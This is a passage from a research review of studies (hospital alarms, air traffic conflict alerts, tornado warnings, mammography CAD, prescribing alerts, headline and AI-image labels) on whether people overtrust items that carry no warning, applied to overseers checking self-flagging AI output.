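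Alarm-fatigue research gives some reason to expect that overseers will open fewer flags if most prove false. It does not support a prediction about how well they will catch errors the AI leaves unflagged. An overseer who gives up on poor flags might use the time saved to read the unflagged text, or might read the whole document less carefully.

Hospitals could use existing methods to study whether monitors lead nurses to check on patients less. The cameras in Philadelphia covered every door and window through which staff could see the patient, so similar recordings could show how often nurses look in without an alarm. On the ward that Bonafide and colleagues filmed, 30% to 50% of patients were usually on a monitor, so the others could serve as a no-flag baseline. However, doctors presumably order monitors for sicker children, whom nurses would visit more often anyway, and this could hide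 any drop in checking that the monitors caused.

### Conflict alerts in air traffic control

Air traffic controllers see aircraft on a radar display, and a conflict alert warns them when two are on course to come too close. Wickens, Rice and colleagues looked for a cry-wolf effect in the records of 495 such alerts (*False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, 2009). Overall, 45% of the alerts were false, and the share ranged from 28% to 58% across control centers. Controllers at centers with a higher share of false alerts left more alerts without a response, but the researchers found no evidence that these were true alerts or that those controllers responded more slowly.

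The companion paper, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, covers 497 alerts at five facilities and adds that aircraft came too close to each other no more often where false alerts were more common. The two papers almost certainly use the same records, so they count as one finding.

The main reason seems to be that controllers did not wait for the alerts. They often changed an aircraft's course before the system reacted, so the alerts were a backup to their own monitoring. They could also compare an alert with the aircraft on the display. In the chemical plant experiments, the cry-wolf effect almost disappeared when people could check an alarm against the raw data. Ruskin and colleagues, one of whom also worked on the 2009 study, attribute the result to controllers' professionalism and constant engagement with the task. They also mention that false alarms may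 sometimes improve controllers' awareness of the traffic.

The way researchers define a false alert could also hide a cry-wolf effect. Ruskin and colleagues note that if a controller resolves a conflict before the alert appears, the alert counts as false. Attentive controllers therefore produce more false alerts. A center could then have a high false-alert rate because its staff are good, and their quick responses would offset any harm from the false alerts. The records cover only five facilities and about 270 true alerts in total, so they would probably not reveal a small delay in responding.

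The FAA field study *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007) compared 607 conflict alerts with recordings of what controllers said. Controllers did not respond to 62% of the alerts at centers handling aircraft en route, or to 44% of those at facilities nearer airports. None of these cases involved an operational error. When controllers did respond to a conflict, they acted before the alert 67% of the time.

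Allendoerfer and colleagues, an FAA team, estimated that 81% to 87% of conflict alerts were unnecessary and urged the agency to make reducing them a top priority. Wickens and colleagues saw no need for substantial changes to the alert algorithm. The samples may overlap, since both included five en route facilities and Wickens commented on the FAA team's analyses. Part of the disagreement is about whether to count alerts that were correct by the system's rules but gave the controller no new information, which the FAA team included in its estimate.

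The study also could not rule out rare disasters. The FAA had requested it after several incidents in which controllers seemed not to have responded properly to alerts. Based on the percentages, about 270 to 380 conflict alerts went unanswered. Even though the study found no errors among them, the true error rate could still be about 1%, which would be far too high in a system that handles thousands of aircraft a day.

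The 2009 study also found that controllers relied more on the alerting system and complied with it less when a conflict was difficult to visualize. Relying on it presumably meant leaving the aircraft alone until an alert appeared. This fits the suggestion by Gadala and colleagues that capable people may go by the absence of a flag when they are unsure. If the same holds for AI-written text, overseers would rely most on the absence of a flag for the claims they find hardest to judge, and the AI may also be most likely to miss its own errors in those claims.

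This is weak evidence, however, because the study compared easy conflicts with difficult ones, not controllers with and without the alerting system. NLR's *Changing approaches to ATM warning and alert systems*, a list of hazards from the Dutch aerospace research center, includes a controller who relies too much on automation and "fails to notice deviation when not alerted", but it does not measure how often this happens.

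Air traffic systems also differ too much for one set of records to represent them all. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) reports that experts classified as false 313 of 315 conflict alerts from 11 months at a West African control center. The American finding that controllers cope when about 45% of alerts are false is weak evidence of how they cope when more than 99% are.

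### Tornado warnings

The public cannot check a warning as easily as air traffic controllers can. About 75% of US tornado warnings in 2008 were false alarms, meaning no tornado touched down in the area and period they covered. Meteorologists call this share the false-alarm ratio, which equals one minus precision.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, used differences in the false-alarm ratio across the country to test whether false alarms put people at risk. They noted that, in theory, people respond less to warnings after false alarms, but that earlier research had found little evidence of this. Using a statistical model of casualties from 1986 onward, they found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with a higher false-alarm ratio, after accounting for other differences.

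The finding matters because it concerns deaths and injuries, whereas most hospital studies measure only response times. But it does not directly show that people ignored warnings. Areas with many false alarms might also have storms that are harder to see, or differ in other ways the model did not fully capture. An area's false-alarm ratio also doesn't show what its residents believed about the warnings.

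Earlier work by Simmons and Sutter found that tornado warnings issued up to about 15 minutes ahead reduced casualties, but longer lead times were associated with more deaths than no warning at all. This may be because people decide a warning was false when no tornado soon follows. If so, they are treating the quiet after an alarm as an all-clear, which differs from trusting a system that has given no alarm.

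Tornadoes are useful for studying the absence of a warning because those that strike unannounced may leave damage and witnesses. Meteorologists can therefore often identify the misses and estimate recall as well as precision. New Doppler radar raised recall, the share of tornadoes with a warning, from 35% to 60%.

If a low false-alarm ratio leads people to trust the absence of a warning, tornadoes that strike without one should do more harm in areas where the ratio is low, all else being equal. Researchers could test this by looking only at those tornadoes. Total casualty figures are not enough because they can include both people who ignored a warning and people who never got one.

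### Unknown truths and unrecorded misses

Most records from working systems do not contain the right answer for each case. The observers in *Nurse Responses to Physiologic Monitor Alarms on a General Pediatric Unit* noted how nurses responded but did not judge whether the alarms were accurate, so their data do not show whether a nurse who ignored an alarm missed an emergency or correctly ignored a false alarm. Drew and colleagues did judge accuracy, but one of their rules was to count a stopped-heart alarm of more than a minute as false if the medical record showed no sign that staff had noticed an emergency. That rule is reasonable for a stopped heart, but if it were applied to slower declines, problems that staff overlooked would be counted as false alarms.

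Differences between hospitals other than their alarms can also affect response times. Nurses in the larger Philadelphia study took about twice as long to respond when family members were in the room, perhaps because they expected the family to call if something was wrong. Researchers comparing two units with different alarm rates could easily mistake the effect of a difference like this for an effect of the alarms.

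Misses are the hardest to study. A monitor records the time of every alarm but logs nothing when it misses a problem. Incident reports can document some misses, but people tend to file them only after something has gone wrong or nearly has, so they cannot show how often the monitor was right not to sound an alarm. Researchers could instead review continuous recordings from patients who had a cardiac or respiratory arrest, but they would need a great many patients. In the San Francisco units, 17 of the 461 patients had an arrest during the month. If the monitors had missed one arrest in ten, a month of data from five intensive care units would have included only one or two cases for studying how staff behaved when no alarm sounded.

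## Clinicians reading cases that the computer failed to mark

Cancers that a computer misses are easier to study than emergencies that a monitor misses, because hospitals keep X-rays. Researchers can find old images of patients who turned out to have cancer, select the ones a computer failed to mark, and ask new readers to judge them with and without the computer's output. The readings without the output provide a baseline for comparison, which alarm records lack.

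Most studies of cases that the computer failed to mark use mammograms, the breast X-rays used to screen for cancer. Computer-aided detection (CAD) software places marks called prompts on areas that may be abnormal. A reader, usually a radiologist, then decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. CAD's designers intended prompts only to draw attention to features that readers might overlook, not to help them judge features they had already noticed.

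### Cancers without a mark

In a British trial of one CAD system, 50 readers each judged 180 cases, 60 of them cancers, once with prompts and once without. On average, the prompts did not significantly change how many cancers or how many healthy women the readers recalled. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography*, wanted to know what readers did when the computer failed. The trial contained too few such cases, so they put together 60 new cases, 30 of them cancers. The computer had correctly marked 10 of the cancers, marked only the wrong places in 11, and marked nothing in 9.

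Twenty readers from the trial judged these cases with prompts. They missed so many cancers that the researchers wondered whether the cases were simply too hard. To check, the researchers had 19 other readers judge the same cases without prompts.

| Cases | Correct decisions with the computer | Correct decisions without it |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers marked correctly (10) | 81% | 90% |
| Cancers marked only in the wrong place (11) | 53% | 66% |
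| Cancers with no marks (9) | 21% | 46% |
| Healthy cases with marks (12) | 92% | 87% |
| Healthy cases with no marks (18) | 94% | 88% |

The unmarked cancers were hard to detect. Readers without the computer missed more than half of them, and readers with it did much worse. Six experienced readers later looked at the cancers again, knowing where each one was, and their ratings suggested that six of the cancers were probably invisible on the X-rays. Excluding those cancers, readers made correct decisions on 33% of the unmarked cancers with the computer and 54% without it.

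### Searching less or explaining a sign away

Alberdi and colleagues propose two explanations. Readers may have searched an unmarked image less thoroughly and never noticed the cancer, or they may have noticed something suspicious but decided it was harmless because the computer had not marked it.

Some direct evidence supports the second explanation. In the handbook chapter *Computer Aided Detection*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues quote a reader who would probably have let a case go, "but seeing the prompt I'll probably recall". Observers also saw readers treat a missing prompt as a reason not to recall. The device's label warned against this, but the warning could only help readers who realized they were doing it.

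The chapter also suggests that readers may become less careful before they see any prompts. A reader who knows that the computer's output is coming may pass over a doubtful feature at first, expecting a prompt to mark it if it matters. If no prompt appears, the reader doesn't go back to it. This reader has followed the label, because they never dropped a finding over a missing prompt, but they still miss the cancer.

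### How much the comparison proves

The researchers could not assign readers to the two groups at random, because they planned the second group only after seeing the first group's results. Twelve of the 20 readers with the computer were radiologists, compared with 6 of the 19 without it. The group with the computer also recalled fewer of the correctly marked cancers, by 9 percentage points. That difference was not statistically significant, but it may mean these readers were generally more reluctant to recall patients. If so, readers' trust in the computer when it marked nothing might explain only about 16 of the 25 percentage points by which the groups differed on unmarked cancers.

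Cancers were far more common than in real screening, but both groups saw the same cases, so this alone cannot explain the gap. The computer's poor performance matters more. It missed two-thirds of the cancers here, compared with roughly 30% in the trial and about 10% in an earlier evaluation. The researchers hid the change from the readers, so the experiment shows what can happen when a detector gets worse without its users knowing.

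Ten of the 20 readers answered a questionnaire afterwards. Four thought the computer had missed the usual share of cancers, and five found its prompts more useful than before because fewer were distracting.

Readers may not have relied too much on the absence of marks, given how informative it was. Their threshold for recalling an unmarked case, on the scale from the digit experiment, was about 0.64 without the computer and 1.18 with it, so reliance was about 0.5. In this set, 60% of healthy cases but only 30% of cancers had no marks, so the absence of marks halved the odds of cancer. Readers without the computer had a *d′* of about 1.1 on these cases, so the ideal response to the halved odds was to raise the threshold by ln(2)/1.1, or about 0.6. The true ideal was probably lower, because the formula assumes that the computer's errors are unrelated to the readers', and both tended to miss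 the same cancers.

Readers who used the computer also had a lower *d′*, about 0.75. This is consistent with a less careful search, but it could also be due to some other difference between the groups.

### Trusting silence when most prompts are false

Only 10 of the 33 marked cases had a mark on a cancer, a precision of 30%. Precision would be far lower in real screening. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* gives the rate of breast cancer as three or four per 1,000 women screened in North America. One evaluation of the same CAD system found about two prompts per case, so screening 1,000 women would produce about 2,000 prompts for three or four cancers.

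The digit experiment found no clear reliance even at 75% precision, so these readers would not be expected to rely on the absence of marks at all. They probably did because unmarked cases were uncommon. In the earlier trial, only about 7 to 13 of the 60 cases in each set had no marks, and readers knew that the computer found most cancers.

In the trial, at least 90% of cancers had a mark somewhere, but so did about four in five healthy cases, so the presence of a mark hardly separated the two. The absence of marks was worth noticing because it was two to four times as common among healthy cases as among cancers. Alberdi and colleagues likewise suggest that the absence of marks may often have been more informative than their presence. People can therefore learn to trust a detector when it marks nothing, even while thinking poorly of its marks, provided that it seldom leaves a case unmarked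 and seldom misses anything.

### The same readers with and without prompts

In *CAD in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2008) avoided comparing different groups by reanalyzing the original trial, in which each reader judged every case with and without the computer. They examined the areas that readers had marked as abnormal in 45 of the less obvious cancer cases. Using the computer reduced how often readers marked cancerous areas by 4.7 percentage points when the areas lacked a correct prompt, and increased it by 1.6 points when they had one. The two effects roughly canceled out, which explains why the trial had found no difference on average.

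This is better evidence than the comparison between groups, and it shows a much smaller effect. It is also closer to checking a partly flagged document, because most of these images had prompts elsewhere. Readers seem to have felt somewhat reassured about an unmarked area even when the computer had marked something else nearby.

The handbook chapter describes similar results from other teams. Taplin and colleagues had 19 radiologists read 341 mammograms with and without CAD. With CAD, the radiologists found more of the visible cancers that the computer marked and fewer of those it did not. Zheng and colleagues varied the quality of the prompts they gave to seven radiologists. When the prompts missed more cancers and included more false marks, the radiologists missed more cancers in unmarked areas. The false marks may have drawn their attention away from those areas. If the only effect of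 false marks had been to make radiologists less willing to assume that unmarked areas were clear, more false marks should have led them to miss fewer cancers there. But the experiment changed both kinds of error, so it cannot show which one mattered.

These losses may not lower the total number of cancers found in practice. A study of more than 200,000 patients at 43 American centers, also described in the chapter, found that CAD barely changed cancer detection but increased recalls and biopsies.

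### Which readers lose

Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions*, used the same trial to study which readers the computer helped. They ranked cancers by the share of readers who missed them without the computer, and readers by the share of cancers they recalled minus the share of healthy women they recalled. The 44 less skilled readers found 1.6 percentage points more of the 45 easier cancers with the computer than without it. The six most skilled readers found about 40% of the 15 harder cancers without the computer and 14.5 percentage points fewer with it.

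The computer correctly marked 82% of the easier cancers but only 27% of the hard ones, so it gave the best readers little help with the cases where they needed it. The result fits Gadala and colleagues' suggestion that capable people who are unsure may base their decision on the absence of a flag.

But the evidence for this explanation is thin. Povyakalo and colleagues chose the cutoff between the groups after seeing where the effects appeared, and only six readers were above it. Those six were selected for how well they had done without the computer, and some may have been lucky in those sessions, though the researchers thought this unlikely to have affected the results much. Their statistical model also estimated that the best readers were harmed most on cancers that the computer had marked correctly. Trusting the computer when it marks nothing cannot explain that, although false prompts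 might have led these readers to doubt correct ones.

### When modern AI reports nothing wrong

More recent AI systems often give a verdict on the whole image. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, had radiologists judge the same 90 chest X-rays, half of which showed lung cancer, in four sessions at least a month apart. The first session used no AI. In the other three, each image was labeled "Normal" or "Abnormal". The radiologists believed the labels came from an AI, but one of the researchers had chosen them.

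The fake AI called four cancers normal. Radiologists failed to recommend a follow-up scan for those four in an estimated 2.7% of readings without the AI and 21% to 33% with it. They always did the session without AI first, but practice should have reduced their misses in later sessions. The bigger weakness is the small sample of four X-rays and five radiologists, which gives only 20 readings per session.

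The labels were similar to the cues in the digit experiment. They had a precision of 84%, 90% of the "Normal" labels were correct, and people saw an explicit all-clear. The miss rate was highest, at 33%, when the radiologists thought the AI's verdict would stay in the patient's file. It was 27% when they thought the verdict would be deleted, though this difference could easily be chance. If the difference is real, some radiologists may have agreed with the AI partly because a recorded disagreement could look bad later.

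Misses fell to 21% when the AI drew a box around the suspicious area on images it labeled abnormal. The researchers suggest that the boxes saved effort on those images and left more attention for the others. More informative flags might therefore help people catch errors in unflagged items. However, the session with boxes always came last, so familiarity with the images could also have helped.

*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) tested a commercial AI on 758 mammograms, half from women with cancer. Of the mammograms the AI flagged, 95% were from women with cancer, but it flagged only 69% of the cancers. Radiologists working in pairs recalled 81% of the women with cancer without the AI and 75% with it. With the AI, they missed 39 cancers they had found without it and found 16 they had missed. They also recalled fewer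 healthy women, 53 instead of 124, so they made more correct decisions overall.

Individual readers switched 168 assessments from suspicious to healthy and only 6 the other way. The woman had cancer in 57 of the 168. Readers seldom changed their minds about features that looked clearly malignant, and more often about subtle signs such as a distortion in the tissue. One would expect this if they were explaining doubtful signs away. They also spent 13 seconds on each case instead of 21, so they may also have searched less.

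The study had only three readers, two of whom co-wrote the paper, and they always worked without the AI first. The high share of cancers also made the absence of a flag an unusually unreliable sign that a woman was free of cancer. Of the 482 women the AI did not flag, 118 had cancer, or about one in four. If four women in 1,000 had cancer, as in ordinary screening, the same recall and false alarm rate would leave cancer in only about one unflagged woman in 770, and precision would fall from 95% to about 6%. The developer's threshold suited ordinary screening, where it would have been far more reasonable for the radiologists to trust an unflagged result.

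*Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing a rating that supposedly came from an AI. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong, compared with 80% and 20% for inexperienced radiologists. Experience helped protect them from wrong suggestions, unlike in the reanalysis by Povyakalo and colleagues. But the wrong suggestions included other incorrect ratings as well as false all-clears, and the experiment compared them with correct suggestions rather than with a baseline of no AI.

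*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a 2026 study, found more skepticism. A radiologist gave a second opinion after a first reading by either an AI or another person. When the first reading was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that reading had come from the AI. Radiologists can therefore trust an AI less than they trust a colleague, though they may still trust it too much when it marks nothing.

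### Prescriptions that trigger no alert

Prescribing software is a clearer example of silence, because it shows nothing when it detects no problem. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, asked 120 medical students to prescribe lists of medicines for nine fictional patients. Each list contained one drug that was dangerous for that patient. The students could look up any drug in a reference guide. They did some cases with no alerts, some with correct alerts, and some in which the software missed the dangerous drug and gave a false alert about a safe one.

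With no alert system, students prescribed the dangerous drug in 49% of cases. Correct alerts cut this to 8%. When the software missed the drug, students prescribed it in 78% of cases, even though the researchers had told them that alerts were occasionally wrong and to always check the guide.

Over the six cases with alerts, half of the alerts were false, and about 14% of the medicines without an alert were dangerous. The instructions had told students that the alerts were highly accurate. This is another case in which people relied on the absence of an alert although precision was low, but these students had little chance to learn how low it was.

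The design does not isolate the effect of a missing alert, because every list with a missed error also had a false alert. Students who had just dealt with the false alert might have felt that they had solved the problem. The instructions also differed. In the cases without alerts, the researchers told students that nothing was checking their work and advised them to use the guide, which may have made them more careful than usual.

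In *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (2019), Lyell, Coiera and Magrabi found that participants spent a smaller share of their time viewing drug references when they had alerts than when they had none. When the alerts were wrong, participants who checked the references less made more errors, although they may also have been less careful in other ways. The study is some of the most direct evidence that a flagging system can reduce checking.

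### Showing prompts after an unaided look

If prompts make readers search less, hiding them until the reader has finished looking might help. American rules require mammogram readers to view the images without prompts first, and Alberdi and colleagues' readers had similar instructions. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, tested the idea with students who had learned to recognize a few cancers. Each student judged 1,000 mammograms per session, including 100 with a cancer. Of those 100, the computer marked 60 correctly, marked the wrong place on 20 and left 20 unmarked.

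Students missed 29% of the cancers overall when the prompts appeared with the image, and 21% when the prompts appeared only after a first decision. The improvement came from images on which the computer had marked the wrong place. Delaying the prompts made no significant difference to how many cancers students missed on unmarked images, and they missed slightly more of the correctly marked cancers.

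In both conditions, students missed cancers most often on images with no marks. Kunar had pasted the cancers into healthy mammograms at random, so, unlike in the earlier studies, the unmarked ones were not systematically harder to see. Even a misplaced mark seems to have made students more likely to report a cancer. Some of those reports may have been right by luck, because students only had to say whether there was a cancer, not where it was.

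Asking people to examine an image unaided first may fail because they know that help is coming. Kunar describes an eye-tracking study by Du-Crow and colleagues in which people examined less of an image before the prompts appeared than when they expected no prompts. Making prompts optional did not work well either. In another of Kunar's experiments, students asked for them on only 34% of images and missed more cancers overall than when the prompts appeared automatically.

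Hiding prompts more thoroughly worked better. AuntMinnie's *Initially hiding CAD findings could improve mammography* describes experiments by Trafton Drew and colleagues in which students searched for a perfect letter T among similar shapes. With ordinary prompts, students were less likely to find a T that the computer had missed. In a second experiment, the computer gave its opinion only on spots the student had already clicked, and its misses had no measurable effect.

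The difference may be that students could no longer see at a glance that an image had no marks. They had to find something suspicious before they could see the computer's assessment of it. An AI writing tool could work the same way, showing a sentence's flag only when the overseer selects that sentence. But this would lose much of the benefit of flags, which is to point out errors that the overseer would never have suspected.

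### Rare errors are easier to miss

People also miss more targets when targets are rare, even with no computer involved. Kunar reports that in a study by Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7% of targets when 50% of images contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe and Van Wert think it happens because people stop searching sooner and want stronger evidence before they report a target. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* notes that many attempts to reduce the effect have failed.

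It also occurs among professionals. *The message matters* cites work by Evans and colleagues, who found that rarity caused expert mammogram readers to miss cancers. Results from Al-Bazzaz and colleagues' study suggest the same. The radiologists who first read the study's mammograms during ordinary screening, where cancer is rare, recalled 61% of the women with cancer and 2% of the others. When half the cases were cancers, new readers working without AI recalled 81% and 33%.

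Errors are rarer among unflagged items (4.5% instead of 10% in the first table of AI output), which complicates the evidence on how a missing flag affects overseers. If overseers followed the pattern Wolfe and colleagues found, the share of errors they missed might rise from 16% to around 21%, or about 2 more of the 40 unflagged errors. They could miss these because they had read many sound items in a row, even if they had no opinion about the flags.

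The effect of rarity differs between the studies. In Alberdi and colleagues' experiment, 9 of the 27 unmarked cases were cancers, compared with half of all cases. Based on Wolfe and colleagues' figures, that difference would raise the miss rate by only two or three percentage points, far too few to explain a gap of 25. In Bernstein and colleagues' study, about 10% of the X-rays labeled normal showed cancer, so rarity might account for roughly 9 of the 18 to 30 extra points. In Kunar's experiments, 26% of marked images contained a cancer but only 3% of unmarked ones did, so rarity could explain much of why students missed unmarked cancers most often.

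An experiment could test whether overseers miss unflagged errors because those errors are rare or because overseers trust items without flags. It would use three versions of the same document. One group of overseers would see it with flags and another without. A third group would also see no flags, but someone would already have corrected the errors that the AI would have flagged. The remaining errors would then be as rare for the third group as they are among the first group's unflagged items, but the third group could not take a missing flag as a sign that an item was correct. If the first group still missed more of those errors than the third, rarity could not explain the difference.

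## Warning labels on some headlines and images but not others

Cancers that a computer fails to mark tend to be hard for radiologists to see as well, so it is difficult to tell how much harm the missing mark does. Researchers who study warnings on news headlines can avoid this problem by choosing at random which false headlines go without a warning. They then compare people's ratings of those headlines with ratings from a group that sees no warnings at all.

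Facebook began adding "Disputed" tags to some false stories in December 2016, but fact-checkers can examine only a small part of what people post. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) studied how these tags affect belief in headlines that don't have them. The effect in the title is a rise in belief in those headlines, caused by the warnings on others.

### Not checked, or checked and found true

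A headline may lack a warning because nobody has checked it or because fact-checkers found it true. In Pennycook and colleagues' model, a reader starts with beliefs about how likely the headline is to be true, how likely fact-checkers are to have examined it, and how often fact-checkers make mistakes. The reader then applies Bayes' rule, as in the earlier calculation for an unflagged item. Whatever the starting beliefs, a warning lowers the reader's confidence in the headline and the absence of one raises it.

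Suppose that half of 100 headlines are true. Fact-checkers pick 40 at random, make no mistakes and put warnings on the 20 that are false. Of the 80 headlines without a warning, 60 are unchecked, and half of those are true. The fact-checkers found the other 20 to be true. In total, 50 of the 80 are true, so a reader's confidence in an unmarked headline should rise from 50% to 62.5%.

If the fact-checkers also mark the 20 true headlines as true, the remaining 60 are all unchecked, and the reader's confidence in them should return to 50%. Under this model, marking true headlines should therefore eliminate the implied truth effect.

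In this example, that result depends on the fact-checkers picking headlines at random. If they focused on suspicious ones and checked 35 of the false headlines but only 5 of the true ones, 45 of the 60 unmarked headlines would be true, or 75%. An AI that mostly checks the passages it finds doubtful would be more like this second case, so its unmarked text would still be somewhat reassuring, even if it also marked the passages it had verified.

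### Two experiments with false headlines

In the first experiment, 5,271 Americans recruited online rated the accuracy of 24 headlines, half of them false, on a four-point scale. One group saw no warnings. The other saw "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers" under six of the 12 false headlines. Converted to a scale from 0 to 1, the average rating of false headlines was 0.220 in the group that saw no warnings. The warnings lowered it to 0.187 for the false headlines that carried them. In the same group, the average rose to 0.229 for false headlines without a warning, and from 0.530 to 0.542 for true headlines.

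The warning's effect on unmarked headlines was tiny, though it was about a third the size of its effect on marked headlines and unlikely to be due to chance. The warning was easy to overlook, and some participants may not have understood it. Of the participants asked about headlines without a warning, 21.5% thought fact-checkers had verified those headlines.

In the second experiment, which used a red "FALSE" stamp across the picture, researchers asked 1,568 people whether they would consider sharing each of 32 headlines. They told participants that the fact-checking site Snopes had checked 75% of the headlines and that a headline without a stamp could be unchecked or true. Another group also saw a "TRUE" stamp on 12 of the 16 true headlines.

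| Share of headlines people would consider sharing | No stamps | "FALSE" stamps only | "FALSE" and "TRUE" stamps |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, stamped | – | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| False, unstamped | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| True, stamped | – | – | 46.0% |
| True, unstamped | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |

When only false headlines had stamps, 38.3% of participants thought that fact-checkers had verified the unstamped ones, even though the instructions had mentioned that they might not have been checked. That share dropped to 16.0% when some true headlines had stamps too. These answers support Pennycook and colleagues' explanation that people infer something from the missing warning.

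### How much trust the missing warning deserved

Every warning in these experiments was correct, so precision was 100%. Recall was 50% in the first experiment and 75% in the second. The results are therefore evidence about how people treat unlabeled items when every warning is correct, but they can't show how precise warnings must be before people start to trust unlabeled items.

People had good reason to trust the unmarked headlines more. Half of all headlines were true, compared with 67% of the unmarked ones in the first experiment and 80% in the second. If the ratings are treated as rough probabilities, someone who gave a false headline a 22% chance of being true, and knew that half of the false headlines had warnings, should have raised this to about 36% when they saw no warning. The average rating rose only to about 23%. Participants did not know what share had warnings, so they could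 not have made this calculation exactly, but on average the lack of a warning clearly did not raise their trust too much.

Warnings also did more good than harm at this level of recall. Across all the false headlines in the second experiment, marked and unmarked, the share that people would consider sharing fell from 29.8% to about 21%. Pennycook and colleagues estimate that warnings would increase average belief in false news and its spread if fact-checkers marked fewer than a third of false headlines. The sharing figures imply a break-even point of about 32%, while the accuracy ratings imply about 25%.

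Both figures assume that people would trust unmarked headlines just as much if warnings were rarer. The researchers doubt this. Under their model, if fact-checkers in the example checked only 10 of the 100 headlines, a reader's confidence in an unmarked one should rise from 50% to just 52.6%. The main danger would be that readers overestimate how many headlines fact-checkers check.

### Marks for items that passed a check

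The "TRUE" stamps did more than the model predicted. They made people less willing to share unstamped headlines than they were with no stamps at all. Pennycook and colleagues take this as a sign that sharing depends on more than perceived accuracy. For example, people may worry about looking foolish if they share an unstamped headline when others have stamps. The drawback was that people became less willing to share unstamped true headlines as well as false ones.

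An AI could similarly mark the claims it has checked against a source and found correct, so that unmarked text would mean "not checked". Overseers could then concentrate on the flagged and unmarked passages. But they would probably come to rely on the marks, as people in the alarm experiments relied on green lights, and the marks would be only as reliable as the checks behind them. Every "TRUE" stamp in the experiment was correct, but an AI's marks might not be. If an AI marked a claim as verified because the claim matched its own memory, the same mistaken belief could produce both the error and the mark. Green highlights that show only a model's confidence have this weakness.

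### Rating a headline and searching a document

Headline experiments measure what members of the public believe or would share, not how thoroughly someone looks for errors. Participants judge every item in turn, so they cannot skip the unmarked ones. Altay, Andı and colleagues (2025) point out in *The small effects of short user corrections on misinformation* that asking people to rate a post's accuracy makes them think about accuracy more than they usually would. An overseer reading a twelve-page report gets no such prompt at each sentence and may hardly look at an unmarked paragraph. The experiments could therefore miss the main way a missing flag does harm.

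Someone checking an AI's work has more reason to be careful than these participants, who lost nothing by believing a false headline. They can also often open the original contract or accounts. Headline warnings also come from fact-checkers judging other people's claims, whereas a self-flagging AI judges its own.

Choosing the unmarked headlines at random makes the comparison fair but less like AI output, in which the unflagged errors may be harder to spot. An overseer who checks slightly less carefully might miss more of those errors than of easier ones, because they take more effort to catch.

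### Labels on AI-made images

Labels that identify AI-made images raise the same issue, since platforms cannot detect all such images. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, showed 877 German Instagram users 12 posts, half with real photographs and half with images made or altered with AI. Two groups saw a label on three of the six AI images, which said "AI-generated" for one group and "Misleading" for the other. Participants rated whether the event in each picture had happened.

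On a scale from 0 to 1, both labels lowered the ratings of labeled images by about 0.09. Ratings of unlabeled images rose by 0.019, about a fifth as much. The researchers call this rise an implied authenticity effect. For real photographs, the rise was 0.024 and statistically significant. For unlabeled AI images, which correspond to an AI's unflagged errors, it was only 0.011 and could be due to chance. The difference between these two rises could also be due to chance, so the experiment does not settle whether labels make people more likely to be fooled by unlabeled AI images.

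*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports a similar effect in two much larger experiments with 11,044 respondents in total. When only some AI images had labels, people rated unlabeled content as more authentic. The labels also made people less willing to believe and share posts whose claims were true.

That second finding shows people can misread what a label covers. An "AI-generated" label describes where an image came from, not whether the accompanying claim is true. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) tested this confusion with 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union. Participants judged the claims in 24 posts, which combined true and false claims with real and AI-made images in equal numbers. One group saw no labels, and another saw a label on every AI image.

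With labels present, people were better at rejecting false claims that came with AI images, but worse at rejecting false claims that came with real photographs. The researchers' statistical model implies a loss of roughly three percentage points for real photographs, about as large as the gain for AI images. People also believed true claims less when the image had a label, so overall they became slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones.

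This is a clearer case of misplaced trust than the headline experiments. Half of the claims in unlabeled posts were false, as in the whole set, so a missing label gave no information about whether a claim was true. Participants may have reasonably expected otherwise from experience outside the experiment, since false stories often come with AI images. The researchers found too few true claims with AI images on fact-checking sites, so they had to rewrite captions to get enough. An overseer would make the equivalent mistake by assuming that an AI that flags doubtful facts has also checked its arithmetic or reasoning.

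A third group saw labels that were sometimes wrong. Four of the 12 AI images had no label and four of the 12 real photographs had one, so the labels' precision was 67%. These participants were about as likely to believe false claims with real photographs as those who saw only correct labels. But they got no feedback and hardly noticed the errors. About 53% of them suspected that real photographs had labels, compared with 49% in the group where none did. The result therefore doesn't show how people respond when they know that labels are imprecise.

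As in the digit experiment, people did not become more confident in their answers when labels were present. They also did not need to believe the labeling was complete. In the group where every AI image had a label, 67% thought they had seen some without one.

### Why some studies find no effect

Several studies report no significant effect on unmarked items. In *Real Solutions for Fake News?*, Clayton, Blair and colleagues (2021) tagged four of six false headlines. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) labeled headlines written by ChatGPT. Altay, Andı and colleagues studied 3,000 people in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom, who saw another user's comment correcting four of six false posts, with or without a link to a fact-check.

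These studies used different rating scales, so the table converts their results to a scale from 0 to 1. Some of the 95% intervals are approximate because the papers give only standard errors or *p*-values.

| Study | Items marked | Effect on marked items | Effect on unmarked items (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pennycook and colleagues, first experiment | Half of false headlines | −0.03 | +0.011 (0.005 to 0.018) |
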